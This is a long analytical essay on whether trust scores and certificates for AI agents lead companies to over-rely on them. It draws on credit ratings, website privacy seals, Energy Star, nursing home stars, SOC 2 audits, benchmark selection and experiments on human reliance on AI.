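In *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, a later study of mortgage-backed securities, He, Qian and Strahan (2016) compared tranches that had one rating with tranches that had several. A single rating can be a warning sign, because the issuer may have asked several agencies and published only the best result. Outside AAA, tranches with one rating had higher losses, and their yields predicted those losses, while the yields of tranches with several ratings did not. Investors apparently relied more on their own research when they had a reason to doubt a rating.

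Professional investors did look past ratings, but perhaps least when the rating was the highest. Buyers of agents might likewise read the audit report of an agent with a middling grade but skip the report of one with the best grade. If the best grade also exempts an agent from human approval, the company would be giving that agent less scrutiny both when choosing it and when using it.

### Attempts to loosen the rules

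After the crisis, lawmakers and regulators tried to undo some of this reliance. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 U.S. financial reform law, required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness. According to GlobalCapital's *Fed Needs To Remove 46 Credit-Rating Rule References*, the Federal Reserve alone had 46 such references.

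The Financial Stability Board (FSB) called for similar changes internationally. In *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010), it asked regulators to remove credit rating agency (CRA) ratings from their rules wherever possible, once they had safe alternatives. Banks and investors could still use ratings as one input, but they were expected to make their own assessments as well. When it announced the principles, the FSB (2010) argued that the official "seal of approval" had reduced firms' own capacity to assess credit risk. This was the regulators' judgment and was not measured, but companies using agents could plausibly face the same danger. A company that lets a score decide for several years may lose the staff who could have questioned it.

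Under its principles, the FSB expected large banks to assess the risk of everything they held. Smaller banks could assess only the investments big enough to affect their results, as long as they understood the risks of their portfolio as a whole. A company could similarly test any agent that can move large sums and accept a certificate for one that only drafts meeting notes. The FSB also advised against contracts in which a downgrade automatically triggers a large demand for collateral. For agents, the equivalent would be to review an agent promptly when its score drops instead of shutting it down automatically.

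Countries followed this advice to very different degrees. American agencies proposed bank capital rules without credit ratings, while GlobalCapital's *US regulators toss out Basel, look to take ratings out of capital* reported that ratings remained central to the European rules. In a peer review, the FSB (2014) found uneven progress and described removing ratings from regulations as only the first step. It also warned, according to Central Banking's *FSB issues peer review on ‘uneven' progress to end credit ratings reliance*, that countries might rely just as mechanically on a few alternative measures.

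Replacing a rating can make a rule less strict. American insurance regulators replaced ratings with a new system for setting capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, found that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system. The new requirements were enough to cover expected losses but not unusually bad ones.

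#### Rules that nobody imposed

Many investors continued to use credit ratings even when no regulator required them to. Investment funds have mandates, which are rules about what their managers can buy. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* reports that 94 percent of American bond funds and 65 percent of European ones used ratings in some way by 2020. The share that did not use them fell by almost half on both continents between 2010 and 2020. According to ECGI's *The Private Use of Credit Ratings*, a summary of related research on American funds, private use of ratings has always been more widespread than use by regulators.

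Funds increased their use of credit ratings in the decade after a crisis that exposed the ratings' weaknesses. This is the most relevant part of the history for companies deploying agents, because their cutoffs are also mostly voluntary. One explanation in the study for the increase is that funds lacked a practical alternative. An investor who hires a fund manager needs a simple way to limit the risks the manager takes. Both can easily check whether a bond is rated BBB− or higher, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether the manager had used good judgment. A company's board could want a cutoff for agents for the same reason, even while knowing that the score is flawed.

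#### Finer grades

Regulators can also keep a rating in a rule and make its categories narrower. The 2021 reform replaced the six categories in the table above with twenty. The capital charge for an AAA bond fell from $0.39 to $0.16 per $100, while the charge for an A− bond rose to $1.02. Insurers now needed extra capital to buy the riskiest bonds in the old top category. Gschossmann and colleagues cite a study by Weinlich that found insurers reached for yield less in publicly rated bonds after the change.

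But Gschossmann and colleagues found that insurers who faced larger increases in their capital charges bought more bonds with private ratings, which agencies do not publish. The share of life insurers' bonds with such ratings rose from about 5 percent at the end of 2020 to 10.4 percent at the end of 2024. These ratings appear generous. Privately rated bonds had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than publicly rated bonds from the same firm, after adjusting for other differences. Privately rated bonds also yielded nearly one percentage point more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade.

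According to the official figures, the reform made the affected insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of the improvement disappeared when Gschossmann and colleagues corrected for generous private ratings. The reform still seems to have helped. A company could face a similar problem if it replaced a single cutoff for agents with ten levels of permission. Its rule would follow the score more precisely, but each department would also gain more by finding a tester who gave its agent a higher score.

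### Security certificates in procurement

Companies already have rules like this for buying software. Buyers often use a purchasing questionnaire to ask whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a vendor's controls over security and, if the vendor chooses, over areas such as privacy or service availability. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organization manages information security. Some buyers also require a minimum grade from a company that rates vendors' security from the outside, by looking for problems such as outdated software on the vendors' public websites.

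This saves work on both sides, since a company with 300 vendors can't audit them all, nor can a vendor host auditors from 300 customers. A requirement also gives careless vendors a reason to improve their controls, because they must meet it before they can sell.

Problems start when a buyer reduces a detailed report to a yes-or-no question. A SOC 2 report describes which systems the auditors examined and any controls that failed their tests. It can also list controls that the customer must provide, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave. If the purchasing team only records that the report exists, the department using the agent may never learn that it has to remove those accounts. A former employee could then log in and tell the agent to issue refunds, even if all the vendor's controls work properly.

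Neither document tests whether an agent makes good decisions. Someone filling in a purchasing form may know this, but if the form has questions about security and none about refund errors, a vendor can pass every stage of the purchase without anyone asking how often its agent pays the wrong customer.

### Scores that set an agent's permissions

Software companies now offer to connect scores directly to permissions, as KavachOS does. *Agentic Autonomy is a Trust Score* (Moses, 2026), written for the data-monitoring company Monte Carlo, proposes that an agent start with tight limits and gain more freedom as its record improves. The score would combine measures such as the share of actions in the past 30 days that no human overrode, how often the agent asked for help unnecessarily, and how quickly people caught its mistakes. This is a vendor's recommendation and does not show that the method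 works.

A score of this kind has a big advantage over a vendor's test results because it comes from the buyer's own jobs, but its weakness is that it depends on how well people supervise. Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of refunds wrong, and reviewers override only the errors they notice. The careful reviewer in the table notices 90 percent of these errors. The hasty one notices 13.6 percent, which is the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study.

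| Reviewer | Refunds overridden | Refunds not overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9% | 91% |
| Hasty | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| No longer reviewing | 0% | 100% |

If the company grants more freedom at a score of 95 percent, the agent will earn it with the hasty reviewer but not with the careful one. Once the agent no longer needs approval, nobody overrides it, so its score rises to 100 percent and the company loses the evidence that could have shown the score was wrong.

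Moses suggests other measures that might help, but they have related problems. Checking whether people's overrides were correct doesn't show which errors they let through, and the time people take to reverse a mistake can be measured only if they discover it. Moses also recommends tracking whether users choose to give an agent more freedom, but this measures their trust in the agent, which can rise for bad reasons as well as good ones. A company could fix much of this by having someone carefully review a random sample of refunds every month, including those that no longer need approval.

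Monte Carlo's experience shows how a trial can limit over-reliance. It released an agent that set up data monitoring without waiting for human review. The agent worked badly for some customers who had not first defined what they wanted from it. They stopped using it, and Monte Carlo withdrew the automatic mode and redesigned the product. Those customers could see that the agent was doing a poor job, but errors in refunds can stay hidden for much longer. Moses also warns that teams tend to go back to doing everything by hand after a bad first experience, so an early failure can lead to under-reliance.

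Other scores are sold as a way to decide whether an agent is ready for use at all. NHIMG, which publishes advice on managing software identities, recommends in a commentary that Collibra's score be used to decide which systems to review first, not as the final authority. If a company instead required a score of 90, departments would have a reason to switch off monitoring, which raised an agent's score from 85 to 100 in the earlier example.

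Insurance could make scores more binding. An insurer such as AIUC could make a certificate a condition of coverage or charge less for a higher grade. Insurers would have a good reason to check whether grades predict losses, because they pay for the mistakes. But they need a history of claims to do this, and agents change so often that last year's claims may be of little use in predicting losses from this year's version. Until insurers have better evidence, a company might keep a higher-graded agent even though another has a better record on the company's own refunds, because switching would raise its premium.

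### What is known about organizations that use agents

No published field study appears to have compared how closely organizations supervise agents with and without a trust score. The case that scores cause organizations to over-rely on agents therefore rests on experiments with individuals and comparisons with older ratings.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organizations on how they manage AI and rated them on a four-level scale. Only about 30 percent reached the third level in their controls for agents. Nearly 60 percent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main obstacle to using AI responsibly. Organizations like these could benefit most from a simple trust score, but they are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

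Organizations that had made someone clearly responsible for AI averaged as much as 2.6 on McKinsey's scale of policies and practices, compared with 1.8 for those that had not. This gives some support to the idea that accountability leads to better supervision, but well-run companies may be more likely both to assign responsibility and to supervise AI well. The scale does not measure how many errors people catch, and the survey did not compare companies that use trust scores with companies that don't.

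Companies with cutoffs could produce better evidence from their own records. If agents no longer need human approval once they score 80, researchers could compare agents that scored 79 with agents that scored 81 and do similar work, as economists compared nursing homes on either side of a star-rating cutoff. The two groups should be almost equally reliable, so a large difference in losses would mostly reflect the rule. Researchers would then have to subtract what the company saved by not checking, because a rule that lets a few more errors through may still save money overall.

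## Which agents get certified, and how scores are gamed

A company's rule about certified agents can make sense at first and stop making sense later, even if the rule, the certificate and the test don't change. What a buyer can infer from a certificate depends on which vendors apply for it and how they prepare for the test, and both can change once vendors see that buyers rely on it.

### When unsound agents apply more often

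Suppose 1,000 refund agents are on the market and 200 are unsound, meaning that each would cost a typical buyer $40,000 in errors. A pilot costs $6,000 and always exposes an unsound agent. A manager who knows nothing else about an agent should run the pilot, because she would lose $8,000 on average by skipping it.

A certifier then introduces a test that passes 95 percent of sound applicants and 60 percent of unsound ones. In the first year, vendors submit 20 percent of the sound agents and 20 percent of the unsound ones. By the third year, they still submit 20 percent of the sound agents, but 60 percent of the unsound ones.

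| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agents that apply | 160 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Unsound agents that apply | 40 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Sound agents certified | 152 | 152 |
| Unsound agents certified | 24 | 72 |
| Unsound share of certified agents | 14% | 32% |
| Average loss from skipping the pilot | $5,455 | $12,857 |

In the first year, the manager is right to skip the pilot for a certified agent, because the pilot would cost slightly more than it saved. In the third year, skipping it is over-reliance, because a certified agent is more likely to be unsound than one picked at random from the whole market. She would do better with an uncertified agent, since only about 16 percent of those are unsound.

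Sound applicants are still more likely to pass the test. In the third year, 43 percent of applicants are unsound, compared with 32 percent of those that pass. But unsound agents apply three times as often, so they have a 36 percent chance of both applying and passing, compared with 19 percent for sound agents. At these application rates, a certificate would be evidence that an agent is sound only if the test passed fewer than about 32 percent of unsound applicants.

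Vendors of unsound agents may well be more eager to apply for certification, because they are less likely to have satisfied customers who can give references and so need another way to reassure buyers. On the other hand, an audit is cheaper for a vendor that already has good controls. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger, but there is some evidence from websites.

### TRUSTe's privacy seal

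TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites in the 2000s. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had its seal with sites that didn't, using safety tests by a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. (Edelman served on the company's advisory board.)

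Among roughly half a million of the most visited sites, 5.4 percent of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by these tests (50 of 924), compared with 2.5 percent of those without one (13,148 of 528,457). The difference remained when Edelman controlled for site popularity. It was smaller but still present among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. A journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same conclusion.

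The seal's earliest members seem to have been trustworthy. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites could profit from it until users noticed the change. However, Edelman had no old test results and judged each year's members by how their sites behaved at the time of the study. A site that was bad in 1998 but had since reformed would have counted as good.

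TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site had to change something before it was certified. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as bad. Edelman had named four untrustworthy members. TRUSTe said that two had since left the program and that a third had never been certified but was on the member list because of a database error.

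Part of this dispute is about what the seal covered. A site that discloses it will share visitors' email addresses can keep its promise and still cause them to get a lot of spam. But visitors who took the seal as a sign that the site was safe, as people often do, would have been misled. The rejection rate is also weak reassurance. If 30 percent of applicants were unsound and a scheme rejected only 12 percent of all applicants, at least a fifth of its members would be unsound.

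The changes TRUSTe required may have improved its members, but Edelman's comparison can't show whether they did. For a buyer deciding how far to trust a certified agent, though, the agent's current quality matters more than how much it has improved.

In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed seals like TRUSTe's as an alternative to broad regulation of online privacy. In 2014 it charged that TRUSTe had deceived consumers by telling them it recertified companies every year. The complaint alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled, paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its process again, so the charge remained an allegation. If it was accurate, even visitors who had read how the program worked would have trusted some seals too much.

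### Certificates without checks

An issuer that doesn't check what applicants tell it may certify almost anything. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested the energy label that Houde studied. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, mailboxes and cell phones, and submitted 20 products that did not exist.

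The program approved 15 of them. One was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials thought that probably nobody had read the product description, because an automated system accepted the application once the energy figures looked plausible. The program approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. It questioned a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20 percent more efficient than any on its list, but approved it after the fake manufacturer confirmed the figure by email.

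The program required independent verification for only four of the 20 products, and the requirement helped only when officials checked that it had been met. They rejected two of the products, a light bulb and a fan, after finding that they lacked the certification. They approved the third, an air cleaner, because they accepted the manufacturer's claim that it met a safety standard. The fourth application was still unanswered when the investigation ended.

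These results show that a dishonest manufacturer could have obtained the label, but not how many did. GAO did not examine later checks, such as tests of products bought in stores and complaints from competitors. Those checks sometimes worked. Competitors' complaints about LG's refrigerators led to an agreement on how to test them, and the government later ordered LG to remove the label from some models. But buyers were relying on the program before any such check. Two of the fake companies received purchase inquiries from real companies that had found them on the program's website.

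Agent scores can have the same weakness. If a vendor fills in a questionnaire about its agent's safeguards and software turns the answers into a grade, the grade measures what the vendor wrote. The manager can ask who ran the tests, then confirm the answer with the tester. In GAO's investigation, the fan and the air cleaner had different outcomes because of that second step.

### Self-reported nursing home stars

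Nursing homes could influence their own star ratings even though government inspectors visited them. The inspectors supplied only one of the rating's three parts, and the homes themselves reported the other two, staffing and clinical measures (Brookings, 2016). Once the formula was public, the homes could see how the rating worked and how many families chose five-star homes.

Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, looked for inflated ratings among 1,219 California nursing homes, using ratings from 2009 to 2013, financial records and patients' complaints. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they first picked out homes that showed no sign of inflation and built a statistical model of those homes' ratings. They then used the model to predict the highest rating each of the other homes could plausibly have earned, and treated any home rated higher than that as a likely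 inflator.

At least 6 percent of nursing homes inflated their self-reported measures, according to UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal point out in *Five star ratings for sub par service* that an average home with three stars from inspectors could reach five through its self-reported measures.

A home that beat its prediction didn't necessarily lie. It might have hired more nurses for a reason the model didn't include. But even if 6 percent is about right, inflation could matter a lot to families who look only at top-rated homes. If 200 of 1,000 homes have five stars, and all 60 inflators are among them, then 30 percent of the five-star homes don't deserve their rating. A manager who considers only agents with the top grade would face the same problem, since vendors have the most reason to fake that grade.

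### Payment by the rated party

TRUSTe charged the websites it certified up to $7,999 a year, so it earned nothing by turning one away. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe says that complaints did have consequences, and cites a company it publicly expelled. TRUSTe was still a nonprofit while its membership was getting worse, so an issuer can have this conflict of interest without having shareholders.

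Accountants now describe similar pressure in the market for SOC 2 security reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, dozens of companies sell software that collects the evidence for an audit, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most can't sign the report because they aren't accounting firms, so some refer customers to a network of firms that can. An accounting firm that depends on these referrals has a reason to work quickly and find few problems.

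One auditor told the magazine that any five reports from some firms would be identical apart from the client's logo. The auditors quoted compete with the cheaper firms and would benefit if buyers came to distrust those firms. The software companies reply that they make audits more efficient and affordable. Both sides may be right, since software that gathers evidence automatically can give an auditor more time to think about a client's risks, but it can also let the auditor skip that step.

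#### Allegations against Delve

In 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver, accused one of these software companies, Delve, of fraud. Nobody has proved the allegations, and Delve's founders deny them. DeepDelver's *Delve* describes a product made up largely of pre-filled forms that customers only had to save. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the author, who claims to be a former client, also alleged that Delve generated fake compliance reports and used auditors who fronted for disreputable foreign firms.

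The founders said the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context," and called them an attack by a malicious actor. The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways." The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. It does not name the vendor or report any findings in the notice.

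Whatever the truth about Delve, a buyer who only checks that a SOC 2 report exists can't tell a proper audit from a fake one. Reading the report may not be enough either, because a template can look convincing until someone sees the same text in another company's report. The AICPA has told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for this. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who suspect a problem may now pull several of a firm's reports, often about five, and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A large company could do the same with the reports its vendors send it.

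### Publishing the best result

A vendor can also inflate an agent's score by hiring several honest, competent testers and publishing only the highest score. Suppose an agent deserves a 77, buyers require an 80, and each tester's score is off by a random amount, typically about 5 points. One tester has a 27 percent chance of giving the agent at least an 80. With three testers, the chance that at least one does so rises to 62 percent.

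This is called rating shopping, and buyers can adjust for it only if they know or suspect it happened. Some investors in mortgage-backed securities apparently treated a single rating as a sign of shopping. Buyers of agents rarely have such a sign. A vendor that shows one good score may have paid for one test or for six. A buyer could ask the vendor to disclose every test it commissioned in the past year, or hire her own tester.

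AI developers can shop in the same way among versions of a model. Suppose ten versions can each answer 80 percent of questions of a certain kind. On a test with 400 such questions, luck alone will typically move a version's score by about 2 percentage points, and the highest of the ten scores will be about 83 percent on average. The developer can truthfully report that score, but the same version would probably score about 80 percent on new questions.

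*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Picking the best version isn't wrong in itself, since some may really be better, but the winner's score will usually include some luck.

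The same study also looked at tuning, which means training a model on material that resembles the test. When the researchers trained a model with more data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate more than doubled on a benchmark built from similar questions. This might help a company whose customers ask such questions, but a company that processes refunds might get no benefit and would then be relying on a score that rose for reasons unrelated to its work.

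When test questions are public, developers can more easily keep tuning their software until it does well on them. Zeng and colleagues, for example, reported a score of 99 percent on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. They described their method openly, so a careful reader could discount the result. Someone who saw only the percentage on a sales page would not have the information to do that.

Keeping the questions secret prevents much of this, but then outsiders can't judge whether the questions are any good. A tester could publish the questions after each round and write new ones for the next. That costs money every time, and the vendors usually pay.

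### Keeping a score informative

A certificate can be reliable even if the rated party pays for it. BBBOnLine, a rival of TRUSTe run by the Better Business Bureau, also charged websites up to $7,000 a year. But it required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated applicants in detail instead of relying mainly on what they said about themselves. By Edelman's measure, only 3 of its 287 certified sites (about 1 percent) were untrustworthy.

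This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Even if sites with the seal had been no better than other sites, there would have been about a 7 percent chance of finding three or fewer bad ones. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with BBBOnLine's seal appeared somewhat worse than the rest, although that could also be chance. The careful checks were also slow. When Edelman wrote, BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new applications. A certifier that checked AI agents this carefully might not finish checking one version before the vendor released the next.

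Restaurant hygiene grades avoid selection and shopping because government inspectors grade every restaurant and owners can't choose a different inspector. Los Angeles County introduced its grade cards in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores improved and estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. For years the grade cards were a leading example of a simple grade that worked.

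Then Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined the illness data over a longer period. They concluded that the apparent benefit came from an unusual salmonella outbreak that had raised illness in Southern California before grading began, and found no evidence that grading had made people healthier. The higher inspection scores could mean that restaurants got cleaner in ways that prevented little illness, or that inspectors became more generous once a few points could decide whether a restaurant got an A. An agent's certifier could likewise report rising scores every year while customers' losses stayed the same, and it would have to collect records of those losses to find out.

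Penalties can make cheating unprofitable even if the certifier checks only a few vendors. Suppose a vendor gains $100,000 in sales by exaggerating its test results, and the certifier thoroughly reexamines a random 5 percent of agents each year. A vendor that cares only about money will be honest if the penalty is more than $2 million. Few certifiers could collect that much, but losing a certificate that most customers require might cost a vendor just as much. Vendors have to believe the threat, though, and Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years.

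Certifiers could also face penalties. Edelman proposes that certifiers be liable for their most careless mistakes, and that regulators publish complaints about the sites those certifiers approve. Liability would give certifiers a reason to turn bad applicants away, but it would also raise the price of a certificate, and some small vendors with good agents might no longer be able to afford one.

ENERGY STAR later improved its checks. The government had announced in December 2009 that independent laboratories would test most kinds of products before they could carry the label. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* reported that the program was revising its certification and enforcement after GAO's investigation. A buyer who began to distrust the label in March 2010 might have done so for too long, and paid for checks that the laboratories were already doing.

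A company can guard against both mistakes by continuing to pilot a random few of the certified agents it buys, even when its rules let it skip the pilot. In the example at the start of this section, pilots of ten certified agents would turn up one or two unsound ones on average in the first year and about three in the third. Few companies buy ten agents a year, so one company's results might take too long to show the change. Companies in the same industry could pool their results if they all tested for the same kinds of failure and reported both good and bad results.

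## One figure compared with none and with more

A score that vendors can game may still be better than none, since a buyer who ignores scores has to choose an agent somehow. Whether the score inflates reliance depends on whether we compare it with no score or with fuller information. Most experiments on stated accuracy compared one figure with another or with none. A recent experiment also included people who had all the information they needed.

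### Choosing from a pool with bad systems in it

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions each. Ten were about whether a patch of skin showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, without seeing its answer first. They earned about 10 pence for every correct answer, whether it was their own or the AI's, and learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

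Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones only 15 percent, much worse than tossing a coin. The six groups of 50 people differed in two ways. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants saw either the systems' names alone or the names with each system's accuracy in earlier tests.

The accuracy figure was useful but imperfect. It was about 90 percent for every good system and a third of the bad ones, and about 65 percent for the other bad ones. A bad system with a high figure represented an AI that does well on a benchmark but fails at real work because of problems in its training data.

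A seventh group, of 30 people, saw the accuracy figure and a rating of each system's training data. The rating was low for every bad system, so these participants could identify a good system with certainty. Erlei and colleagues tested this full disclosure only in the pool with nine bad systems.

The table shows how often a participant who always delegated would have been right in each pool, calculated from the systems' accuracy. The last column shows how often participants actually delegated, combining those who saw the accuracy figure with those who saw only names.

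| Bad systems in the pool | Right if choosing at random | Right if choosing a system with a high figure | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55 percent of the time. Someone that accurate should always delegate in the first pool, delegate in the second only if she can see the accuracy figures, and never delegate in the third.

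In all three pools, showing the accuracy figure made no significant difference to how often people delegated, but people who saw it picked bad systems less often than people who saw only names. They also got more answers right, by about 1.2 in every ten with three bad systems and about 0.8 with six. With nine bad systems the gain was only 0.3, which could easily be chance.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that the figure helped less in the worst pool because people found it harder to use there, or because the more capable participants had stopped delegating. But much of the decline follows from the makeup of the pools. Seven of the eight systems with a high figure were good in the first pool, compared with only one of four in the last.

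#### Does one number inflate reliance?

These results count against the simplest form of the worry, which is that people hand more work to AI once they see a number. They don't rule it out. In the pool with three bad systems, people who saw the figure did delegate somewhat more, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a large increase. (In that pool, delegating more would have been a good decision.)

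The figure did not prevent over-reliance either. In the pool with nine bad systems, participants delegated about a third of their decisions, although they would have done better to answer nearly all of them on their own. They were about as likely to make this mistake with the figure as without it. When asked how many of the ten systems were bad, they guessed too low in the worse pools and too high in the best one, and their guesses improved little with experience.

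More information led to more reliance. People with full disclosure delegated 57.7 percent of their decisions, compared with about 33 percent for the other two groups in the same pool. They also got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. The extra reliance was justified because they could identify the one good system. They still relied on it too little, since delegating every decision would have gotten them about five more right answers out of 30.

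Erlei and colleagues think participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI whatever its rating, but they did not measure any of these. A smaller experiment is consistent with overconfidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants knew their AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, yet they were right only 49.8 percent of the time after seeing its answers. Explanations of the AI's answers did not help. The more confident people had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to give it up when the AI disagreed.

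The benefit of full disclosure is a weak argument for longer reports. Participants did better because full disclosure included the data rating, which was all they needed to find a good system. A simple badge for good training data would have helped them just as much.

The experiment resembles choosing a vendor more than supervising an agent. Participants chose from a new pool every time, so they couldn't learn about a system by working with it, and they couldn't check an answer before it counted. They also knew that a third of bad systems had high accuracy figures, whereas buyers of agents rarely know how often bad systems score well. In the pool with six bad systems, a buyer who assumed that a high figure always meant a good system would expect to be right 90 percent of the time but would be right only 65 percent.

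### When less information helps

Researchers who study how people choose hospitals and health plans have more experience with the other comparison, between a short summary and a longer account. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments on choosing hospitals. A conference abstract about the same work (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2006) describes what the researchers changed for their 303 participants, all working-age adults.

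In the first experiment, people given less information understood the important facts about cost and quality better and were more likely to choose a better hospital. In the second, more people chose better hospitals when only the more important measure was easy to judge. In the third, people did better when a higher number always meant better quality. The benefits were largest for people less comfortable with numbers.

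A manager who struggles with percentages may therefore make a better choice from a short summary than from a full set of results. But Peters and colleagues decided which information was important before they shortened it. If a vendor shortens its results by leaving out the error rate on gift-card refunds, the buyer will make a worse decision.

Adding an interpretation can help as much as removing numbers. According to Medical Xpress (2009), later studies led by Peters found that 54 percent of people chose a higher-quality health plan when they saw its numbers in context, compared with 39 percent without the context. Among older adults, the figures were 54 and 35 percent. The context also made people's moods less likely to affect their choices. If an agent gets 95 percent of refunds right, a useful context might be that experienced staff get 99 percent right, so that a manager doesn't take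 the agent's score for an excellent result.

Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, found less benefit from cutting information. They showed 414 people in the Netherlands 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals. The number of facts slightly affected how well people understood the information but not which hospital they chose. But one hospital was at least as good as the others on every quality measure, so most people could find it without weighing one measure against another. Summaries matter more when one agent is better at refunds and another is better at protecting customers' data.

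In a larger experiment, the options involved a trade-off between cost and quality. *Summarized Costs, Placement Of Quality Stars, And Other Online Displays* (2016) reports that 1,025 adults were much more likely to choose a good-value health plan when they saw a summary of its costs instead of the details. The summary helped people who were good with numbers as much as those who weren't, unlike the shorter displays in the hospital experiments. In a Healthcare Innovation interview about what appears to be the same research, *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer*, one of the researchers said that people were 14 percent more likely to choose a high-value plan when they saw a summary than when they saw five separate cost figures.

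People also chose better when a check mark or blue ribbon identified the high-value plans. This is encouraging only for accurate certificates, because the researchers gave the ribbons to plans that were good value. None of these experiments tested what people do with a misleading summary, or how closely they would watch a hospital or plan after choosing it. They support giving a buyer a short summary when she compares eight vendors, but they don't show how much of the chosen agent's work she should check.

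### Changing what the score shows

A single score could include more detail or carry a warning without becoming a long report. Researchers have tested some of these changes much better than others, and several studies recorded only people's opinions.

| Change to the score | Closest evidence | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure for each output | Experiment with 72 people | Behavior |
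| Stated limitations or warnings | Experiments with 72, 418 and 2,610 people | Behavior in the smallest, ratings and intentions in the others |
| Several ratings plus an overall grade | Interviews with 16 people | Opinion |
| Range instead of one figure | Interviews about hospital comparisons | Understanding and opinion |
| Separate scores by task | Requests from people in interviews | Opinion |
| Expiry after an update | Requests from people in interviews | Opinion |

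#### Confidence in each output

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and a model's. Half also read how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, a wording like the one that made Lai and Tan's participants more careful.

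People who weren't shown the model's confidence used its prediction about equally often whether that confidence was near chance or near certainty. Showing the confidence figures made people use the prediction much more often when confidence was above 80 percent, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60. Reliance therefore increased overall, but mainly where it was warranted. The figures had the same effect on participants who had to choose whether to use the model before seeing its prediction, which is closer to giving an agent permission in advance.

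Yet the confidence figures did not make people's final answers more accurate. When the model was unsure, participants usually found the case hard too, so relying on their own judgment did not help. When the model was confident, they mostly agreed with it already.

If an agent is unsure about a refund, its supervisor can often do better than guess by looking up the order or calling the customer. If the agent's confidence were lower on gift-card orders, she could use it to find most of the risky orders without knowing what they had in common. But her company would first have to check that the confidence figures match how often the agent is right, as Zhang and colleagues did with their model.

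#### Limitations and warnings

Zhang and colleagues also tested how people respond to a known limitation. Half of their participants worked with a model that didn't use marital status, the most useful fact in the census records. These participants knew this and could see each person's marital status themselves, but they relied on the model about as much as the other participants did on the complete one. That was reasonable, because the two models were almost equally accurate (83 and 84 percent). The experiment doesn't show whether people would be more careful if the limitation were serious.

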